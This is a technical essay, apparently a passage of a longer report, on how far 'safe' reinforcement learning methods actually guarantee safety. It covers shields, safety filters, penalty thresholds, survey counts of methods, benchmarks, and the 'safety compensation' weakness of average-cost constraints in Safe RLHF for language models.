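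Suppose the tip of a robot arm must stay within half a metre of a fixed point and is moving along the edge of that circle at 1 metre per second. If the controller updates ten times per second, a straight step along the edge takes the tip about 1 centimetre outside. With a hundred updates, the error falls to 0.1 millimetres. No finite update rate reduces it to zero, and the controller can bring the tip back only after the violation. A margin inside the edge would prevent the violation, as long as the designer knows the arm's top speed.

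A safety filter with a margin still needs a correct model. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and has a filter that must keep it at least 0.5 metres from people. The filter can wait to brake until the robot is 1 metre from a person. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.625 metres to stop, so it stops 0.375 metres from the person, inside the limit.

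The filter also needs a safe action to choose. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes this condition with the viability kernel, the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which a system can avoid failure forever. If someone steps out 0.8 metres ahead of the robot while it is moving at full speed, the robot is immediately outside the kernel, because it needs 0.5 metres to stop and has only 0.3. The filter then has no safe action to choose, however accurate its model is, so its guarantee depends on nobody appearing so suddenly.

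### What recent shields assume

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, so a system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) states that this safety holds within the assumed model. If almost every action carries a tiny risk, a classical shield may block almost all of them. Researchers have therefore developed shields that tolerate a small probability of failure.

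A common type, the $\delta$-shield, gives no guarantee on that probability. It blocks an action if the risk would rise by more than a chosen factor even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Suppose the factor is two, the designer wants a total risk of at most 10%, and the safest policy has a risk of 6% at the start. The shield lets the robot take one action that raises the minimum risk to 10%, then another that raises it to 20%, which is twice the designer's limit.

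Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, a system moves to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to failure. The permitted risk is 50%, so a policy that chooses the dangerous action in only one state is safe, while a policy that chooses it in both always fails. During a run, the shield has information only about the state the system reached, not about what the policy would have done in the other. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both states, it permits the policy that always fails, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a safe policy.

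A designer who wants a more permissive shield may have to accept a weaker guarantee or collect a lot of data. A pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else, keeps the guarantee, but in tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and has a weaker guarantee. Shields built from logs of earlier choices remain safe and permit more actions as the log grows, but a permissive one can need a very large log.

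All these constructions start from known transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead use sampled transitions to compute a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and they design the shield for the worst case in that set. The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure still allowed for the rest of the run, and permits an action only if the worst-case average of the next budgets is no higher than the current one.

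Suppose the warehouse robot's violation budget is 1% and its next action will take it into either a crowded aisle or an empty one. Based on the data, the probability of the crowded aisle is between 0 and 20%. The robot may have a budget of 4% in the crowded aisle and 0.25% in the empty one, because 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. A shield that used a single estimate of 10% would allow 7.75% in the crowded aisle and the same 0.25% in the empty one. If the true probability were 20%, the robot's risk would be 1.75%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found in experiments that shields using single estimates can violate the safety requirement.

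Their guarantee holds for the unknown system itself, both during and after learning, with the stated confidence, but it has conditions. The data must be available before the shield is built, and can come from earlier operation or from a simulator. If the data come from a simulator, the guarantee extends to the real robot only as far as the simulator's probabilities match reality. The safest policy must also meet the limit under the worst probabilities in the set. With few data, the set is wide, and there may be no policy that meets the limit.

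Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how the same mechanism gives different assurances depending on what the designer knows. Their program trains a task policy and a backup policy for safety. The task policy may take an action only if switching to the backup policy immediately afterwards would keep the probability of eventual failure below that step's threshold.

| Version | Source of the risk estimate | Assurance |
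|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | Safety from the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from data | A statistical guarantee |
| Model-free | A safety critic, with no model | Convergence of the learning process |
| Deep | Neural networks that simulate the environment | Safety if the model is correctly calibrated |

The thresholds over a run add up to at most the total permitted risk. As with the union bound, each step of a long run gets only a tiny share, so the backup policy has to be almost perfect wherever the task policy goes. The theorem also requires every starting state to be safe under the backup policy. A robot that has to learn its backup policy by trial and error may not meet this condition at the start of training, which is why the first row of the table differs so much from the third. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the deep version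 reliably reduced violations in their experiments.

### When a penalty is enough

Penalties belong to the lowest of Brunke's levels, but under the right conditions the best policy under a penalty never breaks the limit. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy stays within the viability kernel and also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. In continuous time, a sufficient penalty is anything above

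$$
p^\star = \big(R\tau - V_{\min}\big)\,e^{T_f/\tau} - R\tau .
$$

$R$ is the highest rate of reward available outside the kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state inside it when the agent behaves safely and optimally. $\tau$ is the time over which the agent discounts rewards, and $T_f$ is the longest time a system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. The exponential is needed because the penalty applies only at failure, when discounting has already reduced it.

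They illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 while it falls, so without a penalty it would get more reward by falling. If $\tau$ and $T_f$ are both 1, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed about 4.4. A slower failure requires a much larger penalty. The threshold is 39 if the fall takes 3 units of time and 295 if it takes 5.

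The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the reward. In a simplified satellite problem, any positive penalty was enough when the agent earned reward only at the target position and speed. When it earned the same reward for being near the right position at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the agent could collect reward on its way to a crash. A penalty of 10 times the reward would then be too small by about a factor of ten, even if the designer considered it cautious.

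Beyond the threshold, a larger penalty does no harm in theory. But the theorem covers only the optimal policy, not behaviour during training. It also assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit that the system must never break. If the designer accepts some risk, there may be no penalty that singles out the policy the designer wants. In one example, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an action that earns reward and leads to failure. The risk limit would let it take that action with probability 0.1. With a penalty below 10, the agent always prefers the risky action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 the two are equally good, so the optimal policies include some that fail every time.

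A penalty for failure doesn't guarantee safety if the policy is only approximately optimal. With a penalty of 100, a policy that fails in one run in 1,000 loses only about 0.1 per run on average, ignoring discounting, so training that stops within 0.1 of the best achievable value can end with this policy. A larger penalty increases the average loss but can stop the agent from learning at all. In one test by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle while keeping to a safe strip. A penalty weight of 1 produced policies with very high safety costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

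Neural networks weaken the argument further. The proof depends on the penalty lowering the value of doomed states without affecting the value of safe ones. A network uses the same parameters for both, so changing its estimates for one can also change its estimates for the other. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty makes the resulting policies safe.

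### What a conditional guarantee is worth

A guarantee with many conditions still has an advantage over a good test record, because it ties the risk to particular assumptions that people can examine. Engineers can load the warehouse robot to its maximum weight and measure how quickly it brakes. They can check that each run starts from a state in the safe set, and program the robot to stop if it strays further from its path than the filter assumes. After an accident, investigators would have a short list of assumptions that might have been false. They would have no such list if the developers could report only that the policy averaged 20 charged steps in a simulator.

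The assumptions are hard to confirm before the robot starts work. Brunke and colleagues describe methods that need a known set containing every possible disturbance, and others that need a known limit on how sharply the unknown part of the dynamics can change from one state to the next. Measurements can't prove that such a limit is high enough, because the next measurement might exceed it. Massiani and colleagues also concede that the quantities in their formula are often hard to obtain in practice.

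Testing an assumption may take as much data as testing the robot. Suppose the developers record 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps and never see an error larger than the 5 centimetres their filter allows for. If errors at different steps are independent, they can be 95% confident that a larger one occurs in at most 3 steps per million, and so in at most 0.3% of runs. Finding no violations in the same 1,000 runs would also limit the violation rate to 0.3% of runs, with the same confidence. If the developers then retrain the policy, they have to repeat the violation test, but the measurements of the floor and the brakes still apply to any policy behind the same filter, unless the new one drives in a way that makes the errors larger.

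## How many deep methods called safe give only average or empirical assurance

The number of deep methods that offer only a limit on average cost, or only test results, can depend on which papers are included, what rule is used to grade them, and whether the grade is for the theorem or the software that the researchers ran. A search for papers with "safe" in the title misses *Constrained Policy Optimization*, one of the best-known methods in the field. A rule that accepts any proof of stability would count methods that don't limit the distance from people. Vignola and colleagues have a theorem for the version of their method that uses Gaussian processes, but only test results for the version that uses neural networks.

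Several surveys contain enough detail for a count, and each makes these choices differently.

### A count by safety level

In an appendix to their survey, Brunke and colleagues list most of the works they reviewed, with the kind of model each one uses and whether it satisfies constraints during learning, afterward, or both. Forty-two of the works use a neural network. Brunke and colleagues cover 23 of these in the part on encouraging safety, which they grade Level I, and 19 in the two parts they grade Level II or III.

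| | Level I part | Level II or III parts |
|---|---|---|
| Works that use a neural network | 23 | 19 |
| Satisfy constraints during and after learning | 8 | 7 |
| Satisfy constraints only after learning | 7 | 5 |
| No entry for constraints | 8 | 7 |
| Start with a model of the system | 4 | 18 |

On this count, 23 of the 42 deep works, or 55%, have only Level I assurance. But some of the 42 don't try to keep within a limit. Of the eight Level I works without an entry for constraints, seven train a policy to cope with disturbances or altered dynamics, for example by pitting it against an adversary that tries to destabilise the robot. The eighth learns a cautious policy from recorded data. Another seven works, all above Level I, guarantee only stability. Leaving out both groups barely changes the share, to 15 of 27, or 56%.

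The share at Level I changes more, rising to 20 of 27 (74%), if five of the remaining 12 works at the higher levels are also counted there. Four of the five use data to learn how each action affects a barrier function or a similar certificate, and an error there can let an unsafe action through the filter. The fifth has no prior model and uses reinforcement learning to learn which states are safe. That resembles a safety critic, which the survey puts at Level I.

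In the row for constraints during learning, five of the eight Level I works, including Constrained Policy Optimization, apply the constraint to a whole run, typically as an expected total. For these five, the entry means only that the algorithm tries to keep the average within the budget while it trains.

These percentages are less accurate for the field than for the survey, which ends in 2021 and lists only 42 of more than a thousand publications. The split of 23 to 19 is also partly due to the survey's plan to cover control theory as well as reinforcement learning. The list omits some methods that the survey's text discusses, such as a Lagrangian method that limits conditional value at risk instead of the average.

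### Where the network sits in a guaranteed system

All but one of the 19 higher-level works start with a model of the system, compared with 4 of the 23 at Level I. The guarantee usually comes from that model rather than from the network.

For example, one of the predictive controllers has a linear model of the robot and a network that learns the model's errors. The controller uses the network's predictions to choose a more efficient plan, but it enforces the limits with the linear model and a tube wide enough for every error in an assumed set. If the network is wrong, the robot may work less efficiently, but it stays within its limits as long as the linear model's actual errors are in that set.

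Another controller depends more on its network for safety. The network predicts how far the robot might stray from the planned path, and this prediction sets the width of the tube. Brunke and colleagues point out that training data are rarely exhaustive, so the tube can be too narrow. Both controllers are among the seven works with the strongest entries, but only the first would stay within its limits if its network were badly wrong.

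A network that chooses the actions can also have a guarantee if the developers limit how sharply its output responds to its input. The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness. If it is 2, a change of 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.2. For some kinds of robot, control theory gives a value below which the robot is provably stable. The developers can estimate the constant after training and retrain until it is low enough, or use a training algorithm that enforces the bound. These results depend on a particular structure in the robot's dynamics, and they establish only stability.

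Brunke and colleagues' survey lists the network in each of the seven strongest works as part of a learned model. None of these works appears in the survey's column for model-free networks, which map states directly to commands. In at least one of them, RL-CBF, reinforcement learning also trains the controller, and a barrier function corrects the controller's actions.

Kushwaha and Biron find that research on Lyapunov and barrier functions has moved decisively towards model-free methods since 2017. For the Lyapunov methods, they say it is still an open problem whether a certificate remains valid when a network approximates it and when the robot meets states unlike those in training. Counting every learned certificate as a guarantee would therefore overstate the number of guarantees.

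### Hard guarantees and their denominator

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) report the best-documented search. They looked for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation. Their search required "reinforcement learning" in the title or abstract, "learning" in the title, and a title word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". After removing duplicates, they had 620 papers. They cut these to 160 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 47 by reading more closely.

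The 47 papers out of 620, or 7.6%, are not a reliable estimate of the share that offer a hard guarantee. The 620 include papers that only happened to match the search and exclude relevant ones that didn't, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, which has neither "learning" nor any of the four word stems in its title. The 113 papers that dropped out at the last stage could also have dropped out for different reasons. For example, Krasowski and colleagues excluded methods that verify a policy only after it has finished learning, even though such a policy might have a hard guarantee in operation.

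The guarantees for the 47 methods are not all equally firm either. Some of the methods were designed for disturbances with no upper limit, for which Krasowski and colleagues say hard guarantees are generally unachievable. They included these methods if a bound on the disturbance would make them provably safe. They also note that engineers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. Under such a definition, a stationary warehouse robot is still safe if someone walks into it.

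All 47 use a safety function outside the learning algorithm. Given a state and an action, the function returns 1 if it can verify that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. It may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, which requires a model that covers all the relevant behaviour of the real system. The run must also start in a state where at least one action can be verified as safe. Under these conditions, a deep network can propose any action without compromising safety.

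Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by what happens to a rejected action. Suppose the robot can stop or move at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres per second, and its policy chooses these with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Someone is nearby, so only the first two choices pass the check. The system can handle this in several ways:

| Treatment of unsafe actions | Stop | 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with an emergency stop | 80% | 20% |
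| Replace with a random safe action | 45% | 55% |
| Project onto the nearest safe action | 10% | 90% |
| Mask, so that the policy can choose only safe actions | 33% | 67% |

The robot never exceeds 0.5 metres per second under any of these methods, so they give the same assurance. Their differences affect what the agent tries during training, and therefore how well it learns. On a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Krasowski and colleagues found that all the methods stayed safe and that replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

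Krasowski and colleagues also write that most safe reinforcement learning research treats safety as a soft constraint, but they give no figure. In their view, the main advantage of soft methods is that they don't need an explicit model of the agent or its surroundings. This helps explain why such methods are common in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers often use a neural network because they have no good model.

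### Which quantity the theorem limits

A method can have a rigorous safety theorem that limits only an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 46 entries for representative methods, grouped by the mathematical form of the constraint. It separately marks whether each has a theoretical safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both.

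| Quantity limited | Entries | No safety guarantee marked | Guarantee only during training | Guarantee after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost or expected visits to unsafe states | 26 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Expected cost at each step | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of any violation in a run | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total cost of a run, with probability 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost at each step, with probability 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

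The last column also includes methods with a guarantee during training. More than half of the entries limit an expected total, and all 13 without a marked guarantee are in that group. They include Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian methods that Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym.

The three entries with a guarantee only during training come from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data. Because such an agent takes no actions while it trains, Wachi and colleagues treat it as inherently safe during that time. The warehouse robot's developers could train a policy this way on an office computer without endangering anyone. However, the theorem column lists no guarantee for these entries that covers the robot once it starts work in the warehouse. Adding these three to the 13 gives 16 of the 46 entries without a guarantee on the final policy.

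Vignola and colleagues describe at least five methods in the last column, including DOPE, as designed for tabular problems, so these aren't deep methods. The list contains 17 entries that learn by acting and limit the expected total of a general cost. Eleven of them have no marked guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and DOPE has one both during training and after convergence. Since DOPE is tabular, no deep method in this group has a marked guarantee during training.

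The popularity of expected total cost has a mathematical explanation. Let $V_r$ be the expected total reward of a policy and $V_c$ its expected total cost. If both use the same discount factor, then for any number $\lambda$

$$
V_{r+\lambda c} = V_r + \lambda V_c .
$$

When $\lambda$ is negative, the right-hand side is reward minus weighted cost. The left-hand side is the expected total of a single combined reward, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. Lagrangian methods work this way, so a researcher who already has a deep algorithm for maximising reward needs little more than a way to adjust $\lambda$.

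A limit on the probability of any violation doesn't decompose this way. Wachi and colleagues call problems with this limit quite challenging to solve directly, and find that most researchers rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One of the four entries assumes fully known linear dynamics. Another uses the union bound to replace the probability with the expected number of violations, which is again an expected total.

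### Why the form of the constraint can mislead

Wachi and colleagues classify a limit on expected cost at each step as a limit on averaged safety. But if the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost at a step is the probability of a violation at that step. The constraint then limits that probability, which Brunke and colleagues grade as Level II. The same four entries would therefore count as average-cost methods under Wachi's classification and as chance-constrained methods under Brunke's.

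Two methods in the list, Sauté RL and Simmer RL, require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1, meaning in every run apart from runs with zero probability. For the warehouse robot with its budget of 25, this would be far stronger than a limit on the average, because no run outside that exception could contain more than 25 charged steps if costs are undiscounted.

Wachi and colleagues write the requirement with a discount factor. They show that it is equivalent to a limit at every step, where $\eta_h$ is the budget that remains at step $h$:

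$$
c_h \le \eta_h, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma}, \qquad \eta_0 = 25 .
$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ makes the remaining budget grow while the robot keeps its distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the budget is about 68 after 100 such steps. After 138, the robot can stay too close to someone for all of the remaining 862 steps, because their discounted costs add up to just under 25. The robot could do this in every run and still satisfy the constraint with probability 1.

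For these two methods, the guarantee also applies only after convergence. Developers who stop training when the reward looks good enough don't know whether they have reached the policy that the theorem describes.

### One method, several grades

Five deep methods appear in the text or lists of all three surveys, but the surveyors agree on only one of them. Brunke and colleagues discuss Constrained Policy Optimization and Recovery RL under Level I, and they tested the safety layer on the cart-pole. Like the safety layer, OptLayer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints, but it assumes that the designer knows the constraints exactly.

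| Method | Brunke and colleagues | Krasowski and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Level I | Soft | No guarantee marked |
| Recovery RL | Level I | Probabilistic | No guarantee marked |
| Safety layer | Level I | Probabilistic | During and after training |
| OptLayer | Level I | Hard | During and after training |
| RL-CBF | Level II | Hard | During and after training |

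Brunke and colleagues grade four of the five methods as lacking a probabilistic or hard guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues grade only one that way, and Wachi and colleagues mark no guarantee for two. The share of the same five methods without a guarantee can therefore be 80%, 20% or 40%, depending on who grades them.

Recovery RL seems to belong in the lower grade. Krasowski and colleagues group it with methods that estimate the probability that an action is safe. But the estimate is only as good as the network that makes it, and a method can output a probability without any proof that the probability is accurate. The safety layer has a similar weakness, since the action it selects may satisfy its learned approximation of the constraints but violate the real limit.

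OptLayer probably deserves a higher level than the Level I implied by its place in Brunke and colleagues' survey. If the constraints are known and linear in the action, a correct solver always returns an action that satisfies them. That would be enough to enforce a limit on motor commands. A limit on distance would also require constraints that correctly predict where each command takes the robot.

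Brunke and colleagues put RL-CBF at Level II because it uses a Gaussian process to model the disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues include methods that would be provably safe if the disturbance were bounded, which may be why they classify RL-CBF as hard.

Wachi and colleagues' marks for Constrained Policy Optimization are consistent with one another, but they depend on a choice about which theorems count as a safety guarantee. The method has a theorem limiting how far the cost can exceed the budget, but the survey leaves its safety guarantee unmarked. That is reasonable because the permitted excess can be larger than any possible cost. A count of every paper that contains a safety theorem would include the method.

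### What developers can download

A list of research papers does not show which methods are widely used and which nobody has run since publication. Software libraries give a rough idea of which methods are easy to adopt. Wachi and colleagues record which methods are available in four maintained libraries (OmniSafe, SafePO, FSRL and OSRL) and recommend them as the easiest place to start.

Fifteen of the 46 entries are in at least one of them:

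| Safety guarantee marked | Entries in the libraries |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| During training only, because the method is offline | 3 |
| After convergence only | 4 |
| During training for a method that learns by acting | 0 |

Eleven of the 15 (73%) thus have no marked guarantee on the final policy, compared with 35% of all 46 entries. Two of the other four limit an expected total, and the other two are Sauté RL and Simmer RL. A developer who picked any method from these libraries in 2024 and trained it on a real robot would have had no marked guarantee during training.

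Many of the stronger methods also had their own published code, including OptLayer, the safety layer and RL-CBF. But a method that needs a model of the robot is harder to offer as a general tool, since each user has to supply a different model. A method that needs only a cost signal can run on any simulated task that provides one.

None of these surveys gives a rate for the whole field, and their coverage is uneven over time. Kushwaha and Biron compare their review with seven earlier ones, all of which, they report, stop at 2022 or before. The comparison covers topics such as benchmarks, applications and the use of barrier functions, but not the strength of the guarantees.

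### Theorem and software in recent work

Anyone counting these methods today would still have to choose between grading the theorem and grading the software. For example, two papers from 2026 with "safe" or "safety" in their titles each present a version with a proof and a deep version meant for larger problems.

| Method and version | Quantity limited | Theorem | When it applies | Test evidence |
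|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues, Gaussian process | Expected total cost | Yes, with high probability | Every training episode and the final policy | Safe exploration in experiments |
| Vignola and colleagues, neural networks | Expected total cost | Not for this version | No proven period | Safety Gym and a second simulated suite |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, known probabilities | Probability of breaking a safety rule | Yes | From the start of training | Results in small problems match the theory |
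| Goodall and Belardinelli, neural networks | Probability of breaking a safety rule | Only if the learned model is correctly calibrated | While that condition holds | Fewer violations than similar methods |

If the papers are graded by their best theorem, the first offers an expected-cost assurance and the second a probabilistic one. If they are graded by their deep version, the first offers only an empirical assurance, and the second depends on the network's predictions being calibrated in every situation the robot might meet, which would take a great deal of testing to show. A grader who read only the title and abstract could not tell the theorem's assurance from the deep version's.

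Vignola and colleagues also tested their approach on robot hardware, which gives stronger evidence than simulation alone, but only about particular robots and tasks. They openly distinguish the two versions and describe the neural one as a practical extension.

Two examples are too few to give a rate, but they don't suggest that researchers have stopped at averages. Goodall and Belardinelli call constrained Markov decision processes the most common approach and criticise them for enforcing safety only in expectation. Mestres et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al., also in 2026, chose to limit the probability of a violation over a whole run. Probabilistic theorems now often cover a small or well-understood system but not a deep program.

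### Budgets met and runs without violations

When no theorem applies to a method's software, test results are the only assurance of its safety. In deep safe reinforcement learning, those results are usually averages from simulation.

Safety Gym set the pattern in 2019. Ray and colleagues scored methods on excess cost, which is how far the average number of unsafe steps per run goes over a budget of 25. A robot that uses the full budget in every run therefore scores the same as one that never comes too close to anybody. The score was a fair measure of the problem the methods were trained to solve, which was to keep that average within the budget.

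*CRAX*, the 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, also tests whether the average cost is under a threshold. The Lagrangian version of PPO passed in 23 of 24 settings, so an expected-cost method can do very well on this test even if it isn't marked as having a guarantee.

The number of settings in which the average is under the threshold doesn't show how many runs were free of violations. Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot test it on 128 runs of 1,000 steps and count 3,199 charged steps, so the average cost is just under the threshold of 25. The robot would pass if these steps were spread over all 128 runs, so that it came too close to someone in every run. It would also pass if three runs had 1,000 charged steps each and a fourth had 199, which would leave 124 clean runs.

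The developers could report the number of runs without a violation from the same data, with no more testing. A worker would learn much more about the chance of a violation from that number, but would also need the total cost to see how bad the other runs were. Even if all 128 runs had no violations, a violation rate of up to 2.3% would still be possible at 95% confidence.

Krasowski and colleagues tested provably safe methods against a stricter standard, which was to prevent every violation. The methods met it on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, small systems with a suitable model, for which a verified set of safe states is practical to compute. Comparing these results with those from CRAX doesn't show that either approach is better, because the CRAX methods met a looser requirement on tasks where the agent started without a model.

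Empirical assurance also depends on how realistic the tests are. Brunke and colleagues compared how researchers had evaluated their methods and found that work on encouraging safety relied mostly on simulations, with simple grid worlds also common. Much of the research on constrained Markov decision processes was confined to what they call "rather naive simulated tasks". Work on certifying learned controllers was also mostly simulated but had the largest share of real-world experiments. In that survey, the methods with the weakest theoretical guarantees had a smaller share of real-world experiments, even though they depend most on tests to show that they are safe.

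## Whether the label misleads, and what follows when it does

A developer who downloads a method called safe will usually get a limit on an average, often without a theorem to support it. Whether the name misleads anyone is a separate question. The complaint that it does has four steps:

1. Readers take "safe" to mean that violations are absent, or at least rare, in each run.
2. Many methods with "safe" in their names promise less than that.
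3. Readers do not learn the difference from the papers.
4. As a result, people compare, choose and approve methods on a wrong basis.

The surveys support the claim that many methods provide less assurance than the label "safe" suggests, though the share of methods depends on who grades them. The other claims are about people, and papers on algorithms contain little evidence for or against them.

Readers probably expect violations by a method called "safe" to be rare rather than impossible. Ordinary usage gives this some support, since people call air travel safe although planes occasionally crash. Few, however, would call an airline safe just because its crashes stayed within a budget of 25. What readers expect is still a conjecture, which a researcher could test by showing engineers, regulators and students a paper's title and abstract and asking how often they would expect a violation.

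Even a careful paper can use "safe" for a limit that is much weaker than the word suggests. Vignola and colleagues tested their algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind some tyres, and they write that it "maintains safety at all times". The cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions with the tyres. Their appendix gives a budget of 15, which they chose to allow minor contacts while penalising large collisions. A car that is safe at all times in this sense can therefore hit the tyres, and the budget limits only the average cost. That limit is sensible for tyres, but a reader who stops before the appendix won't know how much contact it allows.

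### A test case from language models

Language models are a better test of whether readers learn the difference, because many later papers restate the same method. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined the constrained Markov decision process with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, a neural network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the network scores highly. A run is one response, and each action adds a word or part of a word.

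Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these judgements, a reward model $R$ learned to score helpfulness and a cost model $C$ learned to score harm, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones. The paper first states this goal:

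$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y .
$$

This is a limit on every response. Dai and colleagues then explain that guaranteeing it for all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, and they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0 .
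$$

Here $d$ is a margin, not the budget it stood for earlier. Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. Changing $d$ can change that probability, but the constraint doesn't limit it. Markov's inequality, which gave such a limit for the warehouse robot, doesn't apply to $C$, because harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. With $d = 0.1$, a model could answer 99% of prompts with slightly harmful responses (cost 0.1) and the rest with harmless ones (cost −20). Its average cost would be −0.101, which satisfies the constraint.

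Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though its second answer is harmful. They also found a model whose average cost was already below the threshold while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

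Their solution, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces each cost with $\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0)$, so that a harmless response counts as 0 and cannot offset anything. The two answers in the example then cost 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the problem becomes

$$
\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big( -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\{C\}^+\big] \Big).
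$$

If a policy has any chance of producing a harmful response, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the expression arbitrarily large. So if some policy never produces a harmful response, the policy that minimizes the expression never does either. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to imposing the limit on every response.

Their program offers less than the theorem. In Safe RLHF, the weight on cost falls once the average is within the limit. In RePO it can only rise, and it keeps rising while any response in the training batch is harmful. But Peng and colleagues cap the weight to keep training under control, and with a cap the method is a penalty, which belongs to the lowest of Brunke and colleagues' levels. The evidence for its safety comes from tests on two small language models:

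| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

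After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet the same cost model scored about 23% of its responses as harmful. RePO reduced that share to about 9%. It also slightly raised both models' helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

The cost model's percentages are probably too favourable, because Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and evaluation. GPT-4, an independent judge working mostly on other prompts, rated about 30% of RePO's responses unsafe. Cost models also make mistakes (those that Dai and colleagues trained classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses correctly), so a language model could keep $C$ at or below zero for every response and still produce harmful text.

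Dai and colleagues also reported that the share of responses their crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. Peng and colleagues' much higher figures for Safe RLHF come from different prompts and judges, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But neither paper's figures show how often a chatbot will produce harmful responses when the public asks it other questions.

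### What later papers made of it

Most later papers describe the constraint correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it as a limit on an expected value, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) calls it an average constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, adds a probabilistic guarantee by using the Seldonian framework, a machine learning approach designed to provide such guarantees. The constraint is still on expected harmfulness, so the guarantee applies only to the average, and harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

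A summary can easily obscure this distinction. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a "high-confidence probabilistic safety guarantee". A reader could mistake this phrase for a limit on the probability of a harmful response.

Two papers from 2026 constrain something other than expected cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* argues that an expected cost can miss rare catastrophes, and compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. For every cost level, the new model's share of responses above that level may be no larger than the reference model's. If 2% of the reference model's responses have a cost above 5, at most 2% of the new model's may, however harmless the others are. Because the limit is relative, the new model may be harmful if the reference model is. *Every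 Sample Counts* applies a separate constraint to each sample, but its relaxed version has soft limits, which allow violations with a penalty.

RePO appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025, so specialists already know about the weakness of the average constraint. But in March 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* still described such expected-cost constraints as the typical way to enforce safety in this kind of training.

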